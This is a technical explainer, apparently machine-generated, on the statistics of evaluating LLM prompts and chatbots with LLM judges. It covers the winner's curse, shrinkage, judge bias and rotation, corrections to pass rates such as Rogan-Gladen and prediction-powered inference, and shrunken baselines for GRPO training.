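The shop will usually install the instruction with the highest average. That average tends to overstate the instruction's true reward, even though each instruction's average is an unbiased estimate. Suppose 16 instructions are equally good, all with a true reward of 7. If each is tested on four replies, with each reply judged four times, the highest of the 16 averages would typically be about 7.9 through luck alone.

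This is the *winner's curse*, the upward error in the score of a candidate chosen because it scored highest. Smith and Winkler introduced it to decision analysis in 2006 as the "optimizer's curse". *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) reports that Smith and Winkler proposed replacing each estimate with its posterior mean. For the shop, that means shrinkage.

### Deriving the size of the error

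Suppose the shop has 16 instructions that do differ, with the usual spread τ² = 0.25. Their averages have variance τ² + V. If the averages are normally distributed, the highest of K is expected to be κ√(τ² + V) above the group mean, where κ is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. κ is 0.56 for two candidates, 1.03 for four, 1.77 for 16 and 2.51 for 100. Here √(τ² + V) is 0.729, so the winner's average is expected to be 0.729 × 1.77 = 1.29 points above the group mean, or about 8.29.

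As the derivation of w showed, a share w of any observed deviation is real on average. This is true of the winner too. Once the shop knows an instruction's average, learning that the other 15 scored lower says nothing more about its true reward. The winner's real lead is therefore 0.471 × 1.29 = 0.61, and the rest is the winner's curse:

(1 − w) × √(τ² + V) × κ = 0.529 × 0.729 × 1.77 = 0.68

So if w is correct, shrinkage already allows for the selection, and the shop shouldn't deduct anything further.

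With 100 instructions instead of 16, the winner's measured lead would rise to 1.83 and its real lead to 0.86. A wider search finds better instructions, but more than half of the measured lead is luck.

### Re-judging and regenerating the winner

By chance, the best-scoring candidate's four replies were probably better than its usual ones, and the judge probably scored them a little too high.

Re-judging the same replies removes only the part of the winner's lead that came from noise in the judging, and the expected lead falls from 1.29 to 1.21. Generating new replies and judging those also removes the part that came from unusually good replies, and the expected lead falls to 0.61. Re-judging alone therefore leaves 94% of the original lead, although only 47% of it is real.

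| Replies × calls per reply | Winner's measured lead | After re-judging | After regeneration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 16 | 2.00 | 1.95 | 0.39 |
| 4 × 4 | 1.29 | 1.21 | 0.61 |
| 16 × 1 | 1.04 | 0.94 | 0.75 |

The noisiest test uses one reply per instruction, and its winner scores higher than the other tests' winners but is actually worse than they are. Four fifths of its apparent two-point lead over the group mean is luck, even though re-judging seems to confirm the lead.

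The new scores have to replace the old ones. If the shop averages the original 4 × 4 result with an equally large new run, the winner's expected lead is 0.95, which is still 0.34 too high.

Regenerating replies to the same few messages does not remove a third kind of luck, which is that the winner may happen to suit those messages. The shop should therefore check its winner on new messages.

### Shrinking the winner's score or testing it again

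Shrinkage needs no new data. It reduces an average of 8.29 to an estimate of 7.61, with a typical error of 0.36 points. But it assumes that the instructions form one group with roughly normal true rewards, and it depends on the estimates of V and τ². An error in w also affects the winner's estimate most, because the winner's average is farthest from the group mean.

A fresh evaluation requires none of these assumptions about the group, and it is unbiased as long as the new replies resemble those the shop will send. Repeating the 4 × 4 test for the winner alone gives a standard error of 0.53, which is less precise than shrinkage. To match shrinkage, the shop would need about 12 new replies, judged once each. That is still far less than the original test, which took 64 replies and 256 judge calls.

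The best estimate combines the shrunken estimate and the fresh average, weighting each by its precision (1/variance). With 16 new replies judged once each, the fresh average has variance 0.094 and the shrunken estimate 0.132, so the fresh average gets a weight of 0.585 and the shrunken estimate 0.415. If the new replies average 7.4, the combined estimate is 7.49, with a typical error of 0.23. Comparing the two estimates also tests the assumptions behind w. They should differ by more than about 0.93 points only 5% of the time, so a larger gap suggests that the group, w or V is wrong.

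If the shop retests its top three instructions and installs the one that scores best, that instruction's retest average is also too high, though by less.

The shop could hold back part of the original data for this purpose, choosing the winner on two replies per instruction and evaluating it on the other two. The estimate would be unbiased but have a standard error of 0.75. The choice would also be worse, with the winner's expected real lead falling from 0.61 to 0.49.

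### When a correction is worth making

Whether to correct the winner's score depends on what the shop wants from it. Berman and colleagues distinguish between the winner's own true value and that of the best available candidate. The best of the shop's 16 instructions has an expected true reward 0.88 points above the group mean. The winner's measured lead of 1.29 overstates the winner's own true lead by 0.68 and the best instruction's by 0.40. The 0.28 difference is the *regret*, the reward the shop loses by not always picking the best instruction. Shrinking every average by the same w doesn't reduce regret, because it doesn't change which instruction comes first.

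Their simulations compared corrections in experiments with two treatments and 20 to 100 participants. No method was best throughout. When the treatments were equally good, cross-fitting removed bias best. It picks the better-scoring treatment on one half of the data and estimates its value on the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two estimates. When the treatments differed by 0.8 standard deviations of an individual outcome, they recommend the uncorrected average for every goal. With a gap that large, the better treatment nearly always wins, so there is little bias to remove and a correction mostly adds noise.

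With only two treatments, there is very little data from which to estimate τ² for shrinkage. Berman and colleagues also simulated experiments with more treatments and a mixture of small and zero effects, based on data from Optimizely, an online platform for randomised experiments. In these simulations, shrinkage had the lowest mean squared error, cross-fitting was best for removing bias in the winner's estimate, and choosing by the uncorrected averages had the lowest regret. The shop's test is closer to these simulations because it has many candidates with modest differences between them.

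A correction can also hurt a team that already has a good instruction and wants to know whether another is better. Many corrections increase the variance of the estimate, so the team may be unable to tell whether switching is worthwhile.

### Programs that improve their own instructions

The curse can build up when a program selects winners repeatedly. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studied language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model received its current instruction and four of its mistakes, then wrote four new versions. The program scored these on a set of test items and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction, a rule called greedy acceptance. Most runs lasted 20 rounds. The tasks were classifying questions (TREC) and bank customers' messages (Banking77), and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

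The scores are right-or-wrong task results, not judge scores, and the model always chose its most probable next token when answering. The noise therefore comes mainly from which items are in the test set, as when an instruction happens to suit the shop's messages.

The four versions' errors are correlated, because all four are compared with the same current instruction on the same items. If that instruction happens to do badly on these items, every new version appears to be a bigger improvement than it is. This shared error doesn't affect which version comes first, so Hu and Tang's formula for the winner's lead is the same as the shop's, except that V contains only the noise specific to each version. This specific noise made up 44% to 60% of the noise variance in a measured gain.

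The shared error does affect the measured gain over the current instruction. On fresh items, this error averages zero over all winners, but not over the winners that the program accepts. Suppose a single new version is truly worse by one standard deviation of the noise. Greedy acceptance keeps it only if the noise pushes its measured gain above zero, which happens 16% of the time. In those cases the noise overstates its gain by 1.53 standard deviations on average, so the program records an improvement of about half a standard deviation when the instruction has got worse by one.

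Such cases were common. In some runs, Hu and Tang also scored every version on 600 held-out items. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of new versions were real improvements by that measure, depending on the model and task.

Hu and Tang also tested shrinkage on these runs, estimating w from each run's own scores, as the shop would. With 16 selection items, only 1% to 51% of the winner's measured lead was real. The winners' average lead was 5.0 points too high without shrinkage, and shrinking by the estimated w brought it within 0.6 points of the held-out average. Individual estimates were much less reliable, since the w from a single run had a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.21.

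### Why stricter acceptance rules did not help

Like most such programs, Hu and Tang's used the same items in every round, so luck on those items increasingly inflated the scores of the accepted instructions. In a pre-registered study of four combinations of model and task, with eight runs of each design, the final score on 16 selection items was 13 to 20 points higher than held-out accuracy. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

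The study also tested rules that were stricter than greedy acceptance. One accepted a new version only if its shrunken gain was positive, with μ and τ² taken from pilot runs. Another chose the winner on half the items and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. With 16 items, the shrinkage rule finished 2.1 points below greedy acceptance in held-out accuracy, with a 95% interval from 4.3 below to 0.1 above. The confirmation rule finished 1.6 points below, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A conventional significance test missed most of the available improvement on TREC because it almost never accepted a new version.

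The shrinkage rule had beaten greedy acceptance by 0.77 points per decision on isolated decisions with fresh items. Hu and Tang suggest that reusing the items may make greedy acceptance strict enough without shrinkage, because new versions must beat the current instruction's score, which is inflated if that instruction was lucky. Their experiments fit this explanation but don't test it in isolation.

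Shrinkage was more useful for reporting a run's total gain. The table shows the average bias and typical error (root mean square) of three estimates of that gain, in percentage points.

| Estimate of the gain | 16 selection items | 64 selection items | 256 selection items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | +10.8 bias, 15.5 error | +6.1 bias, 9.0 error | +1.8 bias, 4.7 error |
| Shrunken | +0.7 bias, 10.7 error | −0.7 bias, 7.6 error | −1.4 bias, 5.3 error |
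| Tested on 64 fresh items | 0.0 bias, 5.7 error | −0.1 bias, 6.3 error | 0.0 bias, 6.7 error |

With 16 selection items, shrinkage removed nearly all the average bias without any new evaluations, but it was no more accurate than a test on 16 fresh items would have been. It corrected too much on TREC, where the early gains were large and real, and too little on the other tasks, where accumulated luck affected every version's measured gain. The test on 64 fresh items needed 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number used in the run. With 256 selection items, the uncorrected score was the most accurate of the three, much as Berman and colleagues found when there was little bias to remove.

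Hu and Tang found the same problem in GEPA, a published prompt optimiser. When GEPA started from a strong prompt and used 16 validation items, its reported improvement was 25 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the held-out improvements were 1.6 and 4.1 points respectively. When the overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times what the formula predicts. The formula treats candidates as independent draws, whereas GEPA builds new prompts from ones that have already done well on the same items.

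But GEPA's prompts were not detectably worse with 16 items than with 256. For the same budget, GEPA could try about ten times as many prompts with the smaller set, which may have made up for choosing among them less reliably.

### Eight rounds of tests on a mental-health chatbot

Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, used shrinkage to correct the results of a similar search on Ash, a mental-health chatbot. SAGE is a system of language-model agents that look for recurring failures in conversations and rewrite the chatbot's prompt. Its scores in this deployment came from users' behaviour, not from a judge. In each of eight rounds, the company randomly assigned users to the current prompt or to one of up to three new ones, and measured how many came back the next day. It then adopted the new prompt with the largest increase if automated checks found no rise in unsafe or sycophantic replies.

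Seven rounds produced a winner, and multiplying the winners' measured improvements gives a 29.4% increase in next-day retention. To correct for the overestimate that comes from selecting winners, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues fitted a common distribution to all 19 new prompts, including the losers. The average effect was +1.02%, with a standard deviation of 1.88% between prompts and an average standard error of 3.05% per prompt. Because the noise was larger than the real differences, the correction kept only 12% to 43% of each winner's deviation from the average. For example, the first winner's improvement of 5.91%, which had a standard error of 5%, shrank to 1.63%. The corrected total was 13.2%, with a 95% interval from 4.4% to 22.7%.

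This interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the fitted distribution as known. Much of the corrected gain comes from shrinking towards +1.02% instead of zero. If the average effect were zero and the spread unchanged, the total would be only about 8%. An average effect of zero is quite plausible, because judging by the reported variances, the estimate from 19 prompts has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points. The correction also handles each prompt separately, although the prompts in a round share a control group, so their errors are correlated.

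A fresh comparison of the final prompt with the original would have avoided these problems. The company didn't run one because its policy forbids keeping users on a prompt it firmly believes is worse. Retention across the whole product rose by 13.7% over the same period, but the app was also changing in other ways, and the paper doesn't treat the rise as confirmation.

### Choosing the best of several replies

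The shop could also use its judge while the chatbot is running, by having the chatbot write several replies to each customer and sending the one with the highest score (*best-of-N selection*). The customer receives that reply, so an unusually good one is a real benefit and only judge noise counts as luck. Here, the right way to check the winner is to judge the same reply again.

With four replies judged once each, the winner's expected lead over the instruction's long-run score is 1.03 × √1.5 = 1.26 points. The judge's reliability for a single reply, w, is 0.667, so 0.84 points of the lead are real. Selecting with a noiseless judge would gain 1.03 points, so selecting with the noisy one achieves 82% of the possible improvement. Under the normal model, this share is always √w, which is also the correlation between the replies' scores and their true quality.

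*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured the same share against outside reference scores. GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Picking the highest-scoring response achieved only 21.0% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have made over a random one.

The usual check, the correlation over all responses, would have missed this. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but most of the variation in both was between prompts. A judge can do well on that measure by predicting which prompts tend to get poor responses, which doesn't help it choose between responses to the same prompt. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. With that correlation, the normal model predicts about 27% of the possible improvement, not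 far from the actual 21%. Because the reference scores came from outside the judge, the shortfall includes both noise and lasting disagreements, and more calls to the same judge would not remove the disagreements.

Ties were another cause. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and 67% of the pairs of responses to the same prompt had equal scores. Landesberg therefore asked it to compare the responses in 7,000 pairs directly. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and GPT-5's selections achieved 61.2% of the possible improvement, up from 21.1%. Where separate scoring had produced a tie but the reference scores differed, direct comparison was right 78.5% of the time, so GPT-5 could often tell the responses apart even when it had scored them equally. The gain is somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful response. Direct comparison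 also did not always help in stricter tests with four responses.

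## Which judge errors can neither averaging nor shrinkage remove?

Averaging and shrinkage reduce errors that change when the shop repeats its test. Judge bias stays the same across repeats, so more calls to the same judge only measure the biased score more precisely. The harm depends on whether the bias is the same for every candidate.

### Shared offsets and candidate-specific bias

Suppose the shop's judge gives every reply 1.5 points more than a customer would. This shared offset raises the group mean by 1.5 points but leaves each instruction's deviation from the mean unchanged, so V, w and the ranking stay the same. The offset matters if the shop uses absolute scores, for example by refusing to install anything that scores below 8. It also matters if different judges score different instructions, because their offsets don't cancel.

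Candidate-specific bias raises some candidates' scores relative to others'. Many judges give higher scores to longer answers regardless of quality, to certain writing styles, or to text from their own model (self-preference).

*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) separates the two kinds of bias with a regression that predicts each score from the grader, the model that wrote the answer, and the combination of the two. The grader term captures a shared offset, and the combination term captures effects such as self-preference. In one of the paper's simulated examples, most of the disagreement between graders came from shared offsets. A standard measure of agreement was below zero, which could have meant that the graders were scoring almost at random, but removing each grader's average leniency made it much higher.

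The regression can also include answer length, but a length effect isn't necessarily a bias, because longer answers may be better. To find out whether they are, the shop would need human scores for the same answers.

### How bias passes for a real difference

The candidate effect is a_i = q_i + b_i, where q_i is the candidate's quality according to human judges, relative to the group mean, and b_i is the judge's bias on that candidate. If the two are independent and each has a variance of 0.25, the instructions' averages in the 4 × 4 design have a variance of 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.281 = 0.781.

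When the shop subtracts V, it gets a spread of 0.5 and a reliability of 0.5/0.781 = 0.64. But only 0.25 of the variance comes from quality, so the right weight for estimating quality is

τ_q²/(τ_q² + τ_b² + V) = 0.25/0.781 = 0.32

where τ_q² and τ_b² are the variances of quality and bias. Without any bias, w would be 0.47. The bias should make the shop shrink its averages more, but it makes the shop shrink them less. An observed 8 becomes 7.64 when the best estimate is 7.32.

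The average squared error around human-judged quality is then 0.25, although the shop would expect 0.18. The error would be the same if the shop had ignored the scores and given every instruction a 7. Collecting more replies doesn't reduce this error. Both weights rise as V falls, but the shop's weight is always twice the right one, and keeping twice the right fraction of each deviation gives the same error as keeping none of it. If the bias varied more than the quality, the shrunken estimates would be worse than ignoring the scores.

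Testing the winner again with the same judge doesn't reveal the bias either. With 16 instructions, the winner's expected lead over the group mean is 1.56 points. Scoring new replies reduces it to 1.00, which removes the winner's curse as measured by that judge, but half of the remaining lead is still bias.

The shop can estimate the right weight by having people score the replies for a sample of instructions, then regressing the human averages on the judge's averages. The slope directly estimates the weight, which is 0.32 here. If each human average has a noise variance of 0.05, the slope has a standard error of about 0.2 with ten instructions and 0.1 with thirty.

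### How much do judges' biases differ?

Besides MT-Bench, Zhu and colleagues had their five models judge one another on MindEval, a set of 50 simulated mental-health support conversations scored from 1 to 5. Their variance model gives each judge a fixed offset from the panel's mean score. They estimated the offsets separately for each model under test, so an offset includes both the judge's general leniency and any extra leniency or harshness toward that model.

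The variance of the offsets ranged from 0.34 to 0.95 on MT-Bench, depending on the model under test, and from 0.13 to 0.52 on MindEval. With one answer per question and one randomly chosen judge, the offset accounted for more than 94% of the variance of a model's MT-Bench score. Averaging over the questions removes most of the other noise but leaves the offset unchanged.

The risk to rankings is smaller than that percentage suggests, because part of the offset cancels when one judge scores every model. The average offset variance on MT-Bench was 0.53. The published mean scores imply that about 0.32 of this came from judges being lenient or strict towards all five models, which cancels, and the other 0.21 was specific to particular models. On MindEval, the two parts were about 0.14 and 0.11.

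Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores on MindEval look like self-preference. It gave itself 4.84 and GPT-5.2 3.39, a gap of 1.45 points, while the other four judges put Claude ahead by an average of 0.26. Qwen 2.5 7B's high score for itself on MT-Bench is weaker evidence. Zhu and colleagues consider it consistent with self-preference, but Qwen gave all five models between 7.87 and 8.02. A judge that couldn't tell good answers from bad ones would produce the same result.

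A judge's leniency on one benchmark also poorly predicts its leniency on another. Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge on MT-Bench but stricter than the panel average on MindEval.

### Why rotating judges beats choosing them at random

Suppose the shop has three judges with offsets of +1, 0 and −1, and six replies to each instruction. If it picks a judge at random for each reply, the offsets add (2/3)/6 = 0.11 to the variance of an instruction's average, because each judge gets exactly two of the six replies only 12% of the time. If the shop rotates the judges instead, each one scores two replies and the offsets cancel in the average.

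Zhu and colleagues call this method CyclicJudge. They compared it with three alternatives, using the same number of judge calls for each, and measured how often each method's top model differed from the full panel's. In the formulas below, σ_O² is the variance of the judge offsets, and σ_J² includes variation in a judge's reactions to particular answers.

| Method | Variance × number of judge calls, excluding the choice of questions | Wrong top model on MT-Bench, 5 calls per question | 50 calls per question |
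|---|---|---|---|
| One judge for everything | grows with the number of calls | 51% | about 50% |
| A random judge for each answer | σ_C² + σ_O² + σ_J² | 33% | 6.7% |
| All five judges on every answer | 5σ_C² + σ_J² | 27% | 2.5% |
| Rotation | σ_C² + σ_J² | 20% | 0.2% |

Having all five judges score every answer also cancels the offsets, but five judge calls then cover only one answer, whereas with rotation they cover five. On MT-Bench, rotation reduced the variance by 27% to 40% compared with random assignment. The order of the questions should also be random. Otherwise one judge might get all the mathematics questions, and the way it scores mathematical answers would be mistaken for its general leniency.

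On MindEval, all three methods that used several judges found the panel's top model every time, so rotation had no advantage in ranking there.

All these results use the panel's own mean as the reference, so they show that rotation reproduces the panel's ranking with less judging, but not that the ranking is right. The models on the panel were also the models under test, so each model's own judgments made up a fifth of its panel score.

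If the shop used a panel of five judges with unrelated biases, the bias variance would fall from 0.25 to 0.05. If half of the original 0.25 came from a bias common to all five, such as scoring long replies too high, the variance would fall only to 0.15.

### When more data makes an interval less reliable

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) proposes a broader accounting called total evaluation error. It splits the variance of an evaluation's average result among the test items, the wording of the judge's prompt, the temperature, the choice of judge, repeated calls, and combinations of these.

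Messing applied it to AILuminate, a benchmark that checks whether models' answers are safe, using 141 answers from four models and a panel of three judges. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance. Judges' differing reactions to particular answers added 16.7%, and their differing reactions to the wording of the prompt added 12.4%. Repeated calls accounted for less than 0.5%. When Messing left out any one judge, the total for the three judge-related sources stayed between 68% and 83%. However, three judges are too few to measure the variance between judges precisely.

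Much of the 43.8% would cancel when the same judge scores all the models being compared. It matters more when estimating what share of a model's answers are safe, which is the usual purpose of a safety benchmark. The analysis has no term for a judge that favours a particular model, so it can't show how much of the variance would remain in a comparison.

Ordinary confidence intervals don't account for the choice of judge, so they become less reliable as the test gets larger. If a judge's offset is half a standard error, the coverage of a 95% interval falls to 92%. With 20 times as many items, the standard error shrinks but the offset doesn't, so the offset becomes 2.2 standard errors and coverage falls to 39%.

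Messing found the same pattern in data from Chatbot Arena. The target was the average result over three judges and five prompt wordings. Intervals based on one judge and one wording had reasonable coverage with 100 matches but only 78% with 2,000. Intervals that allowed for the choice of judge and wording kept coverage at or above 95%.

Averaging over the judges and wordings also increased agreement with human votes. Agreement rose from 67.0% to 72.5% when the judges rated answers on a five-point scale, but only from 68.3% to 69.6% when they compared the two answers directly.

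If a benchmark always uses the same judge and prompt, developers can exploit its consistent errors by submitting many versions of a model and publishing only the best score. Messing projects that a developer who submits 27 versions would gain 41 rating points with a single judge and prompt, even with 3,464 matches per model. The gain would be 10 points with human voting and 7 with the averaged judges.

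With human labels, even a poor judge can be useful to a panel. Li (2026) points out in *Calibrate, Don't Curate* that a judge picking the better of two answers only 30% of the time is as informative as one picking it 70% of the time, since its verdicts can be reversed. On RewardBench 2, Li estimated the probability that each answer was the better one. The average log loss, a penalty for confident mistakes, was 0.006 with all 174 judges and 0.013 with the five most accurate. The method required correct labels for half of the comparisons. When the probabilities were not adjusted to those labels, dropping weak judges sometimes gave better results.

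### Correcting a pass rate with known error rates

Suppose the judge simply marks each reply as acceptable or unacceptable. Its sensitivity, q1, is the share of acceptable replies that it passes, and its specificity, q0, is the share of unacceptable replies that it fails. If a share θ of the replies are acceptable to a human, the judge's pass rate is

p = q1θ + (1 − q0)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect diagnostic tests:

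θ = (p + q0 − 1)/(q0 + q1 − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends this correction for language-model judges. With q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.7, it changes a measured pass rate of 0.6 to (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 0.5. This judge overstates the share of acceptable replies when the true share is below 0.75 and understates it when the true share is above 0.75. It therefore compresses differences between instructions, so a true difference of ten percentage points appears as six.

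Dividing by 0.6 restores the differences but also multiplies the standard error by 1/0.6 = 1.67, even if the shop knows the error rates exactly. In practice, it has to estimate q0 and q1 from replies that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty.

The correction may then be worse than using the labels alone. Lee and colleagues show that, for a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity, both rates must exceed about 85% for the corrected estimate to be more precise than an estimate from the same number of human labels alone. This is true even with unlimited judge calls.

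### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference takes the judge's average verdict on the unlabelled replies and subtracts the average difference between the judge's and the human verdicts on the labelled ones. It doesn't need the judge's error rates, and it also works for scores from 0 to 10.

A tuned version, PPI++, starts from the average human label and adds a fraction λ of the judge's average on the unlabelled replies minus its average on the labelled ones. The best λ is smaller when the judge is less informative.

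Suppose the shop has 400 replies with only a judge's verdict and a random sample of 100 with both a judge's verdict and a human label. The true share of acceptable replies is 0.5. The variance formulas in Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give these results:

| Estimate | Bias | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate | +0.10 | 0.024 |
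| Rogan–Gladen | about 0 | 0.076 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0 | 0.050 |
| PPI++ with the best λ (0.5) | about 0 | 0.042 |
| The 100 human labels alone | 0 | 0.050 |

Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples, prediction-powered inference never has a larger variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimate. They also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena matches between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using the human votes on 10% of the matches as labels. The average width of a 90% interval for Claude's win rate was 0.76 to 0.96 with Rogan–Gladen, 0.35 to 0.44 with prediction-powered inference and 0.27 to 0.30 with PPI++. The 41 to 49 human votes alone would have given narrower intervals, 0.23 to 0.26 wide by the usual formula, so none of the corrections was worth making with judges this weak and so few labels.

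Rogan–Gladen has an advantage when the labelled replies come from a different source. Suppose the shop reuses labels from last year, when 75% of the replies were acceptable. The judge also passed 75% of them because its errors in the two directions cancelled, so its average error was zero. Prediction-powered inference would therefore leave this year's pass rate of 0.6 unchanged, while Rogan–Gladen would correct it to 0.5. Lee and colleagues show that their method tolerates this kind of change as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

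Those error rates may differ between candidates. In the Chatbot Arena data, GPT-4o mini's estimated specificity was 0.74 when Claude's opponent was Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.44 when it was Qwen3-235B, although each estimate rests on only a few dozen labels. Using the same error rates for all candidates can worsen a bias specific to one candidate. Suppose the judge's specificity is only 0.5 for the warm instruction because it passes friendly but useless replies. If half the replies are acceptable, the judge passes 70% of them, compared with 60% for an equally good instruction with the usual error rates. Correcting both pass rates with the usual error rates turns 70% into 67% and 60% into 50%, so the false lead grows from ten points to almost 17.

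Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for groups such as short and long answers. This helps if the shop knows which feature causes the bias. Otherwise, it needs labels for each instruction.

### Correct first, then shrink

These corrections accept more variance in order to remove bias, whereas shrinkage accepts bias in order to reduce variance. The two work well together.

Suppose the judge scores 200 replies to each instruction once, giving V = 1.5/200 = 0.0075. With the specific bias from before, the average squared error after shrinkage is still 0.25. The shop then has both people and the judge score another 20 replies per instruction. If the difference between the judge's score and the human score has a variance of 0.5 across replies, prediction-powered inference removes the bias but raises the noise variance to 0.0075 + 0.5/20 = 0.0325, more than four times as much.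 The shrinkage weight is then w = 0.25/0.2825 = 0.885, and the average squared error after shrinkage is 0.029.

The shop should correct the averages before shrinking them. Suppose the warm instruction averages 8 in a group with a mean of 7, and the labels show that the judge overrates it by one point but is right on average about the group. Correcting first gives 7, and shrinkage leaves it there. With the earlier w of 0.471, shrinking first gives 7.47, and subtracting the full point then gives 6.47. This is too low because shrinkage had already removed part of the bias, and the correction removes that part again.

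Correcting before or after shrinking gives the same result if the shop uses Rogan–Gladen with the same known error rates for every instruction. The formula then divides both the spread and the noise variance by 0.36, so w doesn't change. Corrected shares can fall below 0 or above 1. The shop should clip them to that range only after shrinking, because clipping earlier would distort the group mean and the spread.

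If each instruction has its own labels, V should include the label noise, so estimates for instructions with fewer labels shrink more. If all the instructions share one set of labels, an error in q0 or q1 shifts and stretches all their estimates together. The interval around each final estimate should include that error, but the V that sets w should not.

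## What does shrinkage do when judge scores are used to train a model?

The shop could use the judge's scores to train the chatbot instead of to choose among instructions. In *policy-gradient* training, the chatbot writes replies to a batch of customer messages, the judge scores them, and a program adjusts the chatbot's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. In the simplest version, each reply contributes r ∇log π(y|x) to the adjustment, where r is the score and π(y|x) is the probability that the chatbot writes reply y to message x. The gradient ∇log π(y|x) gives the direction of parameter change that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest.

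If scores average 7, this pushes up the probability of every reply, including the bad ones. Programs therefore subtract a *baseline* b from each score r, which leaves the reply's *advantage*, r − b. With a baseline of 7, a reply that scores 8 becomes more likely and one that scores 6 less likely. The baseline doesn't change the average adjustment, because the probabilities of all possible replies add up to one, so equal pushes on all of them cancel. But it greatly reduces the noise. With one judge call per reply, the average squared multiplier falls from 7² + 1.5 = 50.5 to 1.5.

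The usual choice of baseline is the message's mean reward, which the program has to estimate from a few replies. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, draws several replies to the same message and calculates

advantage = (score − mean score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

GRPO's "group" is the set of replies to one message, so a message now takes the place of a candidate. Two common variants don't divide by the group's standard deviation. Dr. GRPO only subtracts the group's mean, while RLOO subtracts the mean of the other replies.

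### Shrinking the rewards

With one judge call per reply, w is 0.667 for a single reply, so shrinkage multiplies both each reply's deviation from the message's mean and the group's standard deviation by two thirds. GRPO divides the deviation by the standard deviation, so the factor cancels and the advantages stay the same. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that the same is true of any correction that multiplies all the rewards in a group by one positive number and adds a constant.

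The factor doesn't cancel in Dr. GRPO or RLOO. If it is the same for every message, it acts like a smaller step size. It also weakens the advantages relative to the KL penalty, which many training programs use to keep the model close to its original version. Multiplying all advantages by two thirds shifts that balance as much as making the penalty 1.5 times as strong.

Even in GRPO, shrinkage has an effect when some replies in a group have more reliable scores than others. Suppose two replies both score one point above the mean, but the judge scored one of them once and the other four times. Their deviations shrink to 0.67 and 0.89, so GRPO gives a larger advantage to the reply scored four times. Shrinkage also has an effect if the program applies it after dividing by the group's standard deviation.

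### How judge noise changes GRPO's advantages

Judge noise increases the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. The average scores of replies to one message have a standard deviation of 1, but their scores from a single judge call have a standard deviation of √(1 + 0.5) = 1.22. In a large group, a reply whose average score is one standard deviation above the mean therefore gets an expected advantage of 1/1.22 = 0.82 instead of 1. With four calls per reply, the expected advantage is 0.94. In general, noise multiplies the expected advantage by √w, where w is the reliability of a reply's score.

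Dividing by the standard deviation does the most harm when all the replies to a message are equally good. Their scores then differ only because of judge noise, with a standard deviation of 0.71. The division makes their advantages as large as those for any other message, so the model gets an equally large update in a random direction. Without the division, these advantages would have a typical size of 0.71, compared with 1.22 for an ordinary message.

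### Shrinking the baseline

Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Variance*, leave the rewards alone and shrink the baseline. For a batch of n messages with m replies each, their baseline for reply j to message i is

b_ij = (1 − λ) × (mean of the other m − 1 scores for message i) + λ × (mean score of the other n − 1 messages)

They prove that the baseline has the smallest average squared error when

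λ = (n − 1)/n × v/(τ² + v)

where τ² is now the variance of the mean reward between messages, and v is the variance of scores within a message divided by m − 1. Apart from the factor (n − 1)/n, which allows for noise in the batch mean, λ is the familiar 1 − w.

Shrinking the baseline adds bias to the estimate of a message's mean reward but not to the gradient. Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the expected gradient if the baseline doesn't depend on the reply it applies to, and here neither mean in the baseline includes that reply's score. Zeng and colleagues also estimate λ from the other messages only.

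Their rewards are deterministic, so the variance within a message is pure completion noise. If a judge scores each reply k times, judge noise adds to it, and the variance within a message becomes

σ_C² + σ_J²/k

The sample variance of the scores includes both parts, so the method doesn't need to estimate them separately. The gradient stays unbiased as long as the judge scores each reply in its own call. If one call scores the whole group, a reply can influence the other replies' scores and therefore its own baseline.

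Suppose the messages' mean rewards have a variance of 0.8, as in the earlier example with several test messages, and a batch contains 64 messages. With four replies per message and one judge call each, v = 1.5/3 = 0.5 and λ = 0.38. A noiseless judge would give λ = 0.29. The noise in the gradient is roughly proportional to the average squared advantage:

| Replies per message | Best λ | Average squared advantage, RLOO | With the shrunken baseline | Reduction |
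|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 3.00 | 2.04 | 32% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 2.00 | 1.81 | 9% |
| 8 | 0.21 | 1.71 | 1.67 | 3% |

Even a perfect baseline would leave 1.5, because the noise in the reply's own score remains. With four replies, judging each one four times would reduce RLOO's figure from 2.00 to 1.50. That is a bigger improvement than shrinkage provides, but it requires four times as many judge calls.

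The shrunken baseline has to replace GRPO's standardisation. If the program subtracts the baseline and then standardises the results within each group, the baseline cancels out. Zeng and colleagues avoided this in their main experiments by leaving out the division by the standard deviation.

### How much the shrunken baseline helped

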